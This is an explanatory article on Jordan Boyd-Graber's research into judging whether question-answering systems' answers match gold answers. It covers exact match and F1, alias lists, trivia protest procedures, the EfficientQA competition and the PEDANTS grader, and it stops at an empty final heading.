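# Jordan Boyd-Graber's work on answer equivalence and fair evaluation of question answering

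## When do two answers count as the same, and why does text matching get it wrong?

Question answering is a branch of computer science that builds systems to answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers test these systems on datasets of questions with one or more recorded answers, called gold answers. A person or program then decides whether the system's answer, called the candidate answer, is good enough to count. If the grader gets this wrong, the system's score is wrong too, even if the questions are good.

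Jordan Boyd-Graber has worked for years on how to decide whether two answers count as the same. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore lists him as a professor of natural language processing and human–AI collaboration, though he did most of his research on grading at the University of Maryland. According to Maryland Today's *What Is … a Research-Inspired Route to “Jeopardy!”?*, he played quizbowl (a team trivia competition) at the California Institute of Technology, advised Maryland's team, competed on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and built a program called QANTA to play against human teams. He believes trivia competitions judge disputed answers more carefully than AI researchers do.

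### How graders score an answer

The simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the candidate's text is identical to a gold answer after minor clean-up, such as removing punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It is fast, free and easy to understand, but very strict. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give the example of a question about whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806. The gold answer is "Napoleon's", so a system that answers "Napoleon" scores 0.

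Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, or "tokens". Write C for the words of the candidate and G for the words of the gold answer. Then precision P, recall R and F1 are:

$$P = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|} \qquad R = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that also occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. When a question has several gold answers, the grader takes the highest F1.

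Embedding-based scores such as BERTScore try to compare meanings. A pretrained language model turns each answer into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the score measures how close these are, so two answers can score well without sharing a word. But the embeddings of "left" and "right" are also close, as are those of "king" and "queen". *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a small answer grader of the same name, reports that embedding-based graders often accept such pairs as equivalent.

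The last method is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. The term covers two different tasks, which Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A judge without the gold answer has to work out whether the candidate answer is true, while a judge with the gold answer only has to decide whether the two match, which is usually easier. LLM judges cost more than the other methods and also make errors.

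Exact match and token F1 have nonetheless dominated the field, so it matters how they fail. Li and colleagues set two cases side by side. The question "Who is the president of the US in 2023?" has the gold answer "Joe Biden", and the candidate is "Joseph Biden". One word of two agrees in each direction, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. The other question is "When did Joe Biden become the president of the US?", with the gold answer "Jan 20, 2021" and the candidate "2021". The candidate's only word occurs in the gold answer, so precision is 1. It covers one gold word of three, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is again 1/2. (The paper prints the precision and recall of the date the wrong way round, which leaves F1 unchanged.)

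"Joseph Biden" is a correct answer, while "2021" is wrong if the answer should be a full date. Both get the same F1 score, so any threshold on F1 must accept both or reject both.

A threshold on recall would also fail, even though recall is higher for the name (1/2) than for the date (1/3). In an example from Bulian and colleagues, a system is asked what besides sunshine is typical of the weather in Southern California. It answers "rain", where the gold answer is "infrequent rain". Recall is 1/2, as for Joseph Biden, and precision is 1, but the answer is nearly the opposite of the truth. The answer "secondary school" also drops one word from the gold answer "secondary school teachers", but that question asked which *teachers* were retiring, so nothing is lost. How much a missing word matters depends on the question, which neither exact match nor token F1 takes into account.

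### Equivalence and correctness

Another problem with F1 is that it is symmetric, so swapping the candidate and the gold answer doesn't change the score. When a question asks what year World War II ended and the gold answer is "1945", Li and colleagues count "Sep 2, 1945" as correct, though its F1 is again 1/2. If the gold answer were the full date, "1945" would not always be acceptable, but it would get the same score.

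Bulian and colleagues, who worked at Google Research, built this asymmetry into their definition of answer equivalence. On their account a candidate is good in place of the gold answer if it meets two conditions, both judged in light of the question and the passage that contains the answer:

- It has at least the relevant information that the gold answer has.
- It adds nothing misleading, and no excessive superfluous detail.

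The definition thus gives full credit to a candidate that improves on the gold answer. When asked why Warsaw has so many plant species, one system replied that the city lies in the border region of several big floral regions. This reply is plainly better than the gold answer, "location", but its F1 is 0.14.

Answer correctness is a different, broader notion than equivalence, because a candidate can be right even if it doesn't mean the same thing as the gold answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a question about when the Golden State Warriors won the basketball championship. The gold answer is "2015, 2017" and the candidate is "2022". These aren't equivalent, but Li and colleagues accept the candidate because the team did win in 2022. Grading equivalence requires understanding the question and two short texts, while grading correctness sometimes requires knowing about basketball. An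 answer can also be equivalent but incorrect, since any candidate equivalent to a mistaken gold answer is mistaken too.

To measure how often text matching errs, Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 human ratings of answers to questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions people wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. They left out exact matches, which need no rating. Raters judged 55% of the remaining pairs of gold and candidate answers to be equivalent. Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, so the right grade is not just a matter of taste.

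Text matching can lower a system's score substantially. On the SQuAD development set, BiDAF, a system from 2016, scored 71.6% by exact match, 80.8% by token F1 and 83.3% by human ratings. Luke, a much stronger system, scored 89.8%, 95.0% and 96.8%. Exact match underrated both systems, but it underrated BiDAF more, which widened the gap between them from 13.5 points by human ratings to about 18.

Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model on their ratings to predict equivalence. It agreed with human raters on 89.7% of test pairs, against 82.9% for token F1 with the best threshold they found. A version that treated the two answers as interchangeable reached 84.6%, which is decent evidence that the asymmetry matters in practice. But their training data contained only answers that systems had copied out of a passage. In a small experiment with systems that write answers freely, the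 model generally accepted answers with more specific details, such as a middle name or an exact date, and such details may be invented.

### Adding names to the gold answers

If a grader rejects correct answers because the gold list is too short, one remedy is to lengthen the list and keep exact match. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) had tried this a year earlier in *What's in a Name?*. In their motivating example, a question about Apple's chief executive, the gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so a system that answered "Tim Cook" scored zero.

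Boyd-Graber and his colleagues looked up each gold answer in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and added every alias they found. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park, Land Shark Stadium and others. For the TriviaQA dataset, they used aliases that its makers had already taken from Wikipedia. The average number of gold answers per question rose from one to 14 in TriviaQA, from 1.7 to 13 in Natural Questions (real queries to Google's search engine), and from one to 5.6 in SQuAD. The increase was smallest in SQuAD because only a third of its answers had an entry with aliases.

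Si and colleagues used the aliases to grade the same system more generously and, separately, to train a new one. Their system fetched passages from Wikipedia and picked out a stretch of text as its answer. It learned from passages that contained a gold answer, so adding aliases made passages that mention only "Tim Cook" usable for training too. The table gives exact match in percent, averaged over three training runs.

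| Dataset | Training | Graded on original gold answers | Graded with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| Natural Questions | With aliases | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| TriviaQA | With aliases | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD | Original | 18.9 | 19.6 |
| SQuAD | With aliases | 18.3 | 18.9 |

Accepting aliases as correct answers raised the score on all three datasets, by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD. TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are names of entities, which often have aliases. The gain also depends on the source of the aliases. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, an unchanged system gained 4.8 points with aliases from Wikipedia and 2.4 with aliases from Freebase.

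Adding answers to the list can only raise exact match, and a list of every possible string would give every system a perfect score. Si and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they checked by hand whether the newly accepted answers were right. From each dataset they drew 50 test answers that had gone from wrong to right under the longer lists. Of these, 48 were correct for Natural Questions, 50 for TriviaQA and 47 for SQuAD. Some of the rest were debatable rather than plainly wrong. For example, they could not agree on whether "Rufus" is an acceptable answer to who sang "Tell Me Something Good" when the gold answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan" and Chaka Khan sang in Rufus.

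I take this to be a good reply to the objection, though a limited one. -->

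## What do trivia tournaments do that AI benchmarks do not?

Some system will eventually give a correct answer that isn't on the list of gold answers, however long the list is. In a trivia tournament, a player whose correct answer is rejected can protest and may get the ruling changed. AI benchmarks seldom allow protests. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2020) argue that researchers should copy how tournaments write, edit and judge questions.

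The paper is mainly opinion. Boyd-Graber (2019) posted an earlier version alone, under the same title, and described it as "long on opinions and short on experiments". The published version adds a manual check of one leaderboard result but leaves out some of the preprint's examples and shortens its account of protests.

### A leaderboard as a tournament

A leaderboard ranks systems by how well they answer questions, and a trivia tournament ranks people the same way. The organisers of both write the questions or pay someone else to, advertise, keep the questions secret until the event, collect answers and declare a winner. Afterwards, people train on the questions. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger conclude that the best competitor should reliably win on a benchmark, as players expect in a tournament. They concede that trivia writers don't know what users want to find out or which questions are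 hard for computers. But these writers have decades of practice at working out who answers questions better.

The makers of a dataset should try answering its questions themselves, because human players quickly notice unfair questions and tricks that give away the answer. For example, one SQuAD question asks which country, "along with Canada and the United Kingdom", fits a description, and a reader can find the answer by searching the passage for the other two names. Questions should also be unambiguous, hard enough to separate the top competitors, and clear about how specific an answer must be. Competitors should be able to appeal a ruling.

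### Questions with hidden assumptions

Natural Questions, the dataset of real Google queries, includes "what year did the us hockey team win the Olympics". The gold answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men won at ice hockey. These answers assume both a sport and a sex, since the women's team won in 1998 and 2018 and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. The dataset resolves the ambiguity afterward by pairing the question with a Wikipedia page about the men's ice hockey team. Other researchers later reused the questions and gold answers without the pages, so their systems had to guess which sport and sex were meant.

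One Natural Questions example in the preprint asks which supreme court judge has served in the International Court of Justice. The question doesn't name a country, but the gold answer is Dalveer Bhandari, of India's Supreme Court. An expert on the American court could correctly reply that no US justice has done so, and would score zero. Yet the dataset treats "can i buy wine in kentucky on sunday" as unanswerable, because the answer depends on the county. Boyd-Graber points out that Natural Questions fills in missing context for some questions and not for others.

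Both versions argue against counting only one reading of an ambiguous question as correct, because a system can then gain points by sharing the dataset's assumptions instead of by knowing more. They don't object to the ambiguity itself, since people do ask ambiguous questions. Trivia writers try to rule out other readings within the question. One quizbowl question about the television doctor Gregory House includes the warning, "He's not Sherlock Holmes, but his address is 221B."

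### Answers to accept, query or reject

Tournament style guides require a question to make clear early on what type of answer is needed and how specific it must be. A question about a date includes a phrase such as "month and year required", which avoids arguments about whether "2021" is good enough when the gold answer is a full date.

Question writers also tell the moderator how to handle answers they expect players to give. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger quote a physics question that ends by asking for the form of energy "contrasted with kinetic". (They credit it to Robert Chu, while the preprint credits Raynor Kuang.) Their table shows the writer's instructions next to each answer's token F1 score against the gold answer, "potential energy".

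| Player's answer | Instruction to the moderator | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| potential energy | Accept | 1 |
| gravitational potential energy | Accept | 0.8 |
| energy | Prompt (ask for more) | 0.67 |
| potential | Reject without prompting | 0.67 |

"Energy" is true but too general, so the player gets a second chance. "Potential" alone names a different quantity in physics, so the player gets no second chance. Token F1 gives these two answers the same score, and exact match accepts only the answer in the top row.

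The *Gameplay Rules* (2025) of National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT) state the general principle that an answer must show knowledge that is accurate (compatible with every clue) and precise (unambiguous). A moderator may prompt a player who says "Roosevelt" for Eleanor Roosevelt, or "England" for London as the main target of the Blitz, but normally may not hint at what is missing. "John Adams" for John Quincy Adams is wrong, because it is his father's full name. Only the first answer counts, so a player who says "Nixon, Watergate" has answered "Nixon". Li and colleagues adapted trivia rules of this kind for PEDANTS.

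Prompting is harder for a benchmark to copy than lists of acceptable answers, because someone has to ask the system a second question and most datasets record only one reply.

### How a protest works

Even careful writers miss correct answers, so serious competitions have a procedure for adjudication. In American high school and college championships, it has up to five stages:

1. A player or coach lodges a protest. Under NAQT's rules, it can concern the ruling on an answer, the facts in the question or the application of the rules.
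2. Junior staff settle simple cases. They can throw out a question or accept a minor variation, such as "America" for "USA".
3. If they can't settle it, the tournament director, who knows the rules and questions better, decides.
4. If the director can't decide either, perhaps for lack of expertise, he or she writes a summary of the dispute. Both sides must agree to the summary and to the choice of an outside expert.
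5. The expert hears the substance of the dispute without the names of those involved, applies the rules and decides.

*Jeopardy!* has a similar procedure. Every contestant has an advocate from an auditing company, a practice that dates from the quiz show scandals of the 1950s. One clue asked for a type of fiber-optic instrument a surgeon might use to look inside you. The expected answer was "laparoscope", so a contestant who said "endoscope" was ruled wrong. According to the preprint, the contestant's advocate argued with the judges during the commercial break, then wrote a summary without names for a separate panel, which ruled that "endoscope", the more general term, was also correct.

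Exact match and token F1 would both give "endoscope" a score of 0. Adding aliases would probably not have helped, because a laparoscope is a kind of endoscope, not another name for one. The answer was acceptable because the clue didn't ask for anything more specific.

Organizers can also make up for a wrong ruling after the game. In January 2026, *Jeopardy!* producers decided that a response that had lost Stella Trout a game was accurate, according to TV Insider's *‘Jeopardy!’ Bosses Give Contestant Another Chance After Admitting Mistake*. They invited Trout to the 2027 Tournament of Champions.

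Tournaments don't correct every error, however. NAQT hears a factual protest only if it could change who wins, so a team that lost by 50 points can't dispute a 10-point answer. This rule makes sense for finding a winner, but people also cite benchmark scores as measures of ability, so an error in a benchmark matters even if the ranking stays the same. A benchmark would therefore need a more thorough procedure for correcting errors than a tournament has.

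Boyd-Graber and Börschinger propose that all teams submit their systems to a secret test at the same time. The organisers then reveal the questions and gold answers, the teams protest, and the organisers compute scores only once the disputes are settled. This would require a new, smaller test set every year.

The published paper compares two systems on SQuAD, XLNet and a later version called XLNet-123. The later version led by almost four points of F1, 98 to 94. The two researchers read 100 of the cases in which it had beaten the older system and judged about two-thirds of these wins to be spurious. In 56, the two systems' answers were essentially identical, in seven the list of accepted answers lacked a correct alternative, and in five the question was bad. They didn't examine the older system's wins, which may have been just as spurious, so the sample doesn't show how much of the lead was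 real.

### How many questions a test needs

Good grading is not enough if the test is too small. A question that every system gets right, or that none can answer, doesn't help to find the best one, and a question with a faulty gold answer may mislead. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger write ρ (rho) for the share of questions that do help. They then simulate a contest between two systems that answer a useful question correctly with probabilities a and b. On a test of N questions, the scores are random draws:

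$$R_A \sim \text{Binomial}(\rho N, a) \qquad R_B \sim \text{Binomial}(\rho N, b)$$

They run the contest 5,000 times and look for the smallest N at which the better system wins 95% of the time. They report that 2,500 questions are enough if all are useful, but 15,000 are needed if only a quarter are.

A standard approximation provides a check. The difference between the two scores has mean ρN(a − b) and variance ρN[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]. The better system wins 95% of the time if the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives:

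$$N = \frac{1.645^2\,[a(1-a)+b(1-b)]}{\rho\,(a-b)^2}$$

For accuracies of 50.5% and 49.5%, N is about 13,500 at ρ = 1 and 54,000 at ρ = 0.25, several times the paper's figures. The published caption doesn't give the accuracy gap behind those figures, and the preprint's caption mentions a gap of 1%. A gap of two points near 50% accuracy fits much better, with about 3,400 and 13,500 questions. The fit is still rough, because the formula makes the larger test exactly four times the size of the smaller one, while the paper's figures differ by a factor of six. If the gap is one point, a test needs several times as many questions as the paper suggests.

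The simulation also draws the two scores independently, although real systems answer the same questions and often get the same ones right. If exactly one of the two systems is right on only 10% of the questions, about 2,700 questions are enough to detect a one-point gap at ρ = 1. The simulated gap applies only to the useful questions, so at ρ = 0.25 a one-point gap would appear on the leaderboard as a quarter of a point.

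Tournament editors raise ρ in two ways. They spend most of their effort on "the bubble", the questions most likely to decide between the top teams. They also use pyramidal questions in quizbowl, beginning with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. Players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer, so a single question can separate an expert from someone who needs the last clue. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger put quizbowl's ρ at nearly 1.

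### A practical test

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest at a major machine learning conference that soon let Boyd-Graber and others compare automatic grading with human judgement. Teams built systems to answer new questions collected in the same way as Natural Questions. Of the four tracks, one had no size limit, one limited the whole system to 6 GiB of storage, one limited it to 500 MiB, and one rewarded the smallest system that reached 25% accuracy. The organisers first graded by exact match against up to five gold answers per question.

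Three people then rated each answer from the top systems. Each rater worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and noted whether it was ambiguous. They then marked the answer "definitely correct" (right on a usual reading), "possibly correct" (right on some reading) or "definitely incorrect". An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters chose that label, and as possibly correct if at least two chose either "definitely correct" or "possibly correct". The table gives accuracy in percent.

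| Track | System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | MS UnitedQA | 54.00 | 65.80 | 78.12 |
| Unrestricted | FB Hybrid | 53.89 | 67.38 | 79.88 |
| 6 GiB | FB system | 53.33 | 65.18 | 76.09 |
| 6 GiB | Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.17 | 62.01 | 73.83 |
| 6 GiB | BUT R2-D2 | 47.28 | 58.96 | 70.33 |
| 500 MiB | UCLNLP-FB | 33.44 | 39.40 | 47.37 |
| 500 MiB | NAVER RDR | 32.06 | 42.23 | 54.95 |
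| Smallest | UCLNLP-FB (29M) | 26.78 | 32.45 | 41.21 |

Under the strict label, most systems' accuracy was 20–25% higher in relative terms than under exact match. The gains ranged from 5.7 to 13.5 percentage points and were uneven enough to change the winner in two tracks. In the 500 MiB track, UCLNLP-FB won by 1.4 points on exact match, but NAVER RDR won by 2.8 points with human raters. In the unrestricted track, FB Hybrid overtook MS UnitedQA, which had led by 0.11 points on exact match.

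Exact match provided weak evidence for these narrow leads in any case. By the formula above, establishing a lead of 1.4 points at these accuracies takes about 6,300 questions, even at ρ = 1. The exact-match percentages are all consistent with a test of only 1,800 questions.

Min and colleagues examined 50 questions where raters had judged an answer definitely correct even though it matched no gold answer. In 60% of them, the two answers meant the same thing, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". Another 20% had an ambiguous reference to a person or event, and in 14% the answers differed in specificity, as with "October 1982" and "7 October 1982".

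The human grades were also open to dispute. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed only 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous, with a kappa of 0.23. The three raters chose three different labels for "Pittsburgh Steelers" as the answer to who has the most Super Bowl rings.

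Ambiguity affected the ranking less than the argument about hidden assumptions might suggest. When Min and colleagues kept only the unambiguous questions, about half of the total, the top systems scored around 80%, but their order hardly changed. Min and colleagues write that it didn't change at all, though in their table MS UnitedQA and the 6 GiB FB system swap second and third place. Both of the winners that human raters had preferred stayed ahead.

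The organisers also staged a match against trivia experts. Five human teams first played the organisers' baseline systems, and only two of them came out ahead. The best team, which included professors and trivia champions, then met the winning systems over 50 questions. Each question had up to three phases:

- For three points, a single player buzzed in against a 500 MiB system.
- For two points, the team conferred for 30 seconds against a 6 GiB system.
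- For one point, the team also saw search results and faced an unrestricted system.

Most questions ended in the opening phase, where the humans had a distinct advantage. The computers had a slight advantage in the 6 GiB phase. Only four questions reached the last phase, and the humans correctly answered one of them, about the second-largest city in Ethiopia.

A human judge researched the answers and could overrule the gold list. For the question of what it means to "cross over the rainbow bridge", "to pass away" was acceptable, although the list had only "heaven". The match applied tournament grading to search queries, but the organisers had removed questions that were too ambiguous or whose answers change over time. It therefore shows that such grading works on selected queries, which are easier to judge than the full range.

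### Asking to learn and asking to test

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that human judging is expensive and that automatic scores are useful while a team is building a system, but they want human judgement for the official comparison. They also admit that quizbowl is complicated to program for and poorly suited to some questions. In the preprint, they add that quizbowl covers mostly academic subjects and little common sense.

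Not every tournament rule would change a leaderboard much. Quizbowl players lose points for interrupting with a wrong answer, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports tests of a similar penalty on 31 language models that could answer multiple-choice questions or abstain. On a set of school science questions, the ranking with the penalty had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by plain accuracy, about the same as when the researchers only reworded the instructions (0.93).

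A deeper objection is that trivia questions are unlike the questions people ask when they want to know something. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber (2021) discuss this objection in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, which describes two approaches to research. One aims to serve users who don't know the answer, and the paper names it after Cranfield, where Cyril Cleverdon compared library indexes. The other tests the answerer with questions whose answers the asker already knows, and is named after Manchester, where Alan Turing wrote about machine intelligence.

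Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber argue that contests built to test people need far fewer questions than datasets of user queries. People accepted that IBM's Watson had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions after 122 answers, while those datasets have thousands of test questions and may still be too small. This example is weaker than it looks, because by the formula above, 122 questions are enough to detect only a gap of about ten points or more when accuracy is near 50%. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger had also dismissed the *Jeopardy!* buzzer as a gimmick to make good television, because players must wait for the end of the clue and then press at the right moment.

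The survey *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) notes that the two purposes are often hard to tell apart. For example, an applicant might ask which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree, but the question comes from SQuAD, whose writers could see the answer as they wrote.

What counts as a good answer still depends on why the question is asked. If a user asks when Raphael painted the Mona Lisa, a helpful system should point out that Leonardo painted it, whereas an examiner should have removed the mistake beforehand. An examiner can also ask for more detail. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber imagine a system that answers "Bush" when asked who appointed Antonin Scalia to the US Supreme Court, then "George W. Bush" when asked to be more specific. Under NAQT's rules, a moderator shouldn't ask for more detail after "Bush", because Ronald Reagan appointed Scalia.

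## How does PEDANTS grade an answer, and how well does it work?

PEDANTS is a small program that compares a candidate answer with a gold answer and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". Zongxia Li, Ishani Mondal, Huy Nghiem, Yijun Liang and Boyd-Graber built it to apply trivia rules at almost no cost. They published it in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Li, Mondal and colleagues had described earlier versions in two 2024 papers, *CFMatch* and *PANDA (Pedantic ANswer-correctness Determination and Adjudication)*.

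### Seven rules

The rules come from NAQT's guidelines, a casebook of *Jeopardy!* rulings and the grading of the EfficientQA contest. To choose among them, the researchers studied 1,688 answers to reading-comprehension questions and 800 examples from Bulian and colleagues' test set. Exact match and people disagreed on 600 of the 800, and people agreed with Bulian and colleagues' trained grader on the other 200. The researchers excluded rules that matter only for human players, such as whether "cone" is an acceptable pronunciation of "koan", leaving seven. Most of the examples below are from their tables.

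| Rule | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Widely recognised aliases count | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew" | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV" |
| 2. Numbers and dates must be exact, unless the question asks for an approximation | "Sep 2, 1945" for "1945" | "18 feet" for "16–20 feet" as the height of a giraffe |
| 3. An answer may give less detail if it keeps the essential information | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Show" for "The Late Late Show with James Corden" |
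| 4. An answer may add detail that doesn't contradict the question or the gold answer | "August 3, 2009" for "2009" | "beetle and Formicidae" for "beetle" (Formicidae are ants) |
| 5. Shared words are not enough; the meaning must match | "not made with beer" for "no", when the question is whether two cocktails contain beer | "a rock" for "a boulder" |
| 6. An irrelevant or inaccurate answer is wrong | (none) | "formation of the Premier League" for "first Super Bowl", when the question is which came first |
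| 7. A right answer counts even if it isn't on the list | "2022" for "2015, 2017" as the years the Warriors won | (none) |

The rules still leave room for judgement. Li and colleagues accept "solar energy from sun" for "solar radiation from sun" in their table of examples, but reject the same pair in the instructions they wrote for GPT-4. The rules also don't let a grader ask for a more specific answer, as a moderator can, so an answer that is true but too general must be marked either right or wrong.

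### From the rules to a verdict

PEDANTS uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. One model predicts the type of question (who, why, how, what, when, where or which), and another predicts which of the seven rules applies. Each outputs seven probabilities.

PEDANTS then computes token F1, precision and recall, and encodes the words of the question and both answers with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the text at hand and rare elsewhere, so "Soviet" counts for more than "of". In its basic form, the weight of word w in text d is:

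$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

Here tf is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts and df is how many of them contain the word.

A third logistic regression combines everything. Write t for the question-type probabilities, r for the rule probabilities and x for the TF-IDF values. The other letters are weights that the program learns from graded examples:

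$$z = b + w_1F_1 + w_2P + w_3R + \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x} \qquad \Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Token F1 is 1/2 both for "Joseph Biden" in place of "Joe Biden" and for "2021" in place of "Jan 20, 2021". The first question begins with "who" and falls under the alias rule, while the second begins with "when" and falls under the rule on exact dates. With made-up weights, z could be 4F1 − 1.5, plus 0.5 for a "who" question about an alias and minus 1.5 for a "when" question about a date. Then z is 1 for the name and −1 for the date, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so PEDANTS would accept the name and reject the date. In effect, the question type and the rule move the F1 threshold up or down.

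Precision and recall also let PEDANTS accept an answer that is more detailed than the gold answer and reject one that is less detailed. If the gold answer is a full date and the candidate is "2021", precision is higher than recall, and the reverse is true if the two answers are swapped.

One weakness of PEDANTS is that it has no list of which names are short for which. "Jill Biden" and "Joseph Biden" have the same overlap with "Joe Biden", so when the question is also the same, PEDANTS can distinguish them only through the weights it has learned for "Jill" and "Joseph", either directly or through the predicted rule.

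### Training on examples from GPT-4

No existing dataset followed the seven rules, so the researchers made one. They wrote five to ten graded examples per rule and asked GPT-4 to produce more, which gave 4,234. They checked 50 of these and disagreed with GPT-4 most often on numbers. For example, GPT-4 often treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent.

They then had GPT-4 check its own verdicts. Of 50 examples where its second verdict differed from its first, the second matched the researchers' judgment on 39. They also checked another 300 examples, mostly about numbers, by hand, changing the verdict on 180 and throwing out 65 as invalid. They report that this left 3,989 examples, but that total is correct only if they also dropped the 180 they had corrected.

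Even after GPT-4 had checked its own work, 60% of a sample made up mostly of number questions needed correcting. Humans did not check most of the other generated examples. The researchers added 9,090 human-graded examples from Bulian and colleagues to the generated ones, for a total of 13,079.

The PANDA version tests whether the new examples help. The researchers trained one grader on a similar mixture and another on all 23,260 of Bulian and colleagues' ratings. On answers from two large language models, the mixture raised agreement with people by 18 to 38 percentage points. On answers from Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model that gives short answers, the change ranged from −0.8 to +4.7 points. The examples clearly helped, but this doesn't show that the rules did, because the mixture also contained a wider range of questions and answers, while all of Bulian and colleagues' answers came directly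 from a passage.

### How often it agrees with people

The published tests cover eight datasets. Three have short gold answers: NQ-Open (Google queries), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and NarrativeQA (questions about stories). Four generally have longer ones: CoQA (conversations about a passage), BioMRC (biomedicine), MS MARCO (Bing queries) and MOCHA, which already had human grades. The eighth is a set of disputed *Jeopardy!* answers.

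For the rest, the researchers hired annotators online and gave them the seven rules. Two people graded each of 6,626 short answers and disagreed on 801, or 12.1%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves. The annotators followed the same rules that PEDANTS was trained on, so the tests measure how well PEDANTS agrees with people who apply those rules. People without the rules might grade differently.

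It is unclear which answers the annotators saw. According to the appendix, they graded only answers that exact match had rejected, but the number of short answers is 17,602 in one sentence and 17,272 in the next. The PANDA version gives 24,258 for the same three datasets. The selection matters because answers identical to the gold answer are easy to grade, so leaving them out lowers every grader's agreement with people, and lowers exact match's the most.

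The PANDA version gives detailed results for the three short-answer datasets. PANDA had no separate predictors for question type and rule, so its results are only a guide to how PEDANTS performs. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Answering model | Exact match accepts | PANDA accepts | GPT-4 accepts | PANDA agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.4 | 61.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |
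| NQ-Open | LLaMA 2 7B | 4.4 | 42.2 | 42.6 | 82.7 |
| NQ-Open | Flan-T5 XL | 10.8 | 22.9 | 19.2 | 88.4 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.0 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 88.8 |
| NarrativeQA | LLaMA 2 7B | 19.1 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| NarrativeQA | Flan-T5 XL | 44.8 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 82.5 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 85.4 |
| HotpotQA | LLaMA 2 7B | 20.3 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 85.3 |
| HotpotQA | Flan-T5 XL | 60.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 80.5 |

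PANDA agrees with people 80% to 89% of the time, which is close to the 88% that two people reach, but some of these figures are less impressive than they seem. On NarrativeQA, GPT-4 accepted nearly all the answers. If people did too, a grader that accepted everything would do as well as PANDA or slightly better. Likewise, a grader that rejected everything would do slightly better than PANDA on Flan-T5's answers to NQ-Open, once exact matches are removed. The other five rows are much better evidence that PANDA works, because it agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time, while a grader that always gave the same verdict would, by the same estimate, agree only 53% to 67% of the time.

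A grader can also make mistakes and still rank systems correctly. Pairwise ranking accuracy measures this. If M is a system's score from the grader and H its score from people, it is the share of pairs of systems that both put in the same order:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(i,j): \operatorname{sign}(M_i-M_j)=\operatorname{sign}(H_i-H_j)\}}{\#\{(i,j)\}}$$

The table allows a rough check of how well each metric ranks models, with GPT-4's judgments in place of people's. Three models on three datasets make nine pairs. PANDA orders eight of them as GPT-4 does, and exact match orders six. In the one pair where PANDA disagrees with GPT-4, GPT-4 scores the models only 0.4 points apart. With only nine pairs, a difference of two is weak evidence that PANDA ranks models better.

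In the CFMatch version, Li and colleagues report that about 90% of 250 examples had a right answer that exact match rejected. They had selected these examples, so the figure isn't a general error rate. The PANDA version allows a better estimate, because annotators there accepted 57.7% of the 24,258 answers that exact match had rejected. If every answer exact match accepted was right, then exact match missed roughly two-thirds of the right answers. That share depends on which models are graded, since models that write full sentences seldom match a gold answer exactly.

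The case for PEDANTS is stronger on speed, size and price. It graded 10,000 answers in one minute and took up 5 MB. GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost $120, and Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade other models' answers, took 1,123 minutes. GPT-4's price is less certain than the times, because the PANDA version reported about $9 for 10,210 answers. But PEDANTS is free and gives the same verdict every time, so researchers can run it repeatedly while they train a system.

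### Where it goes wrong

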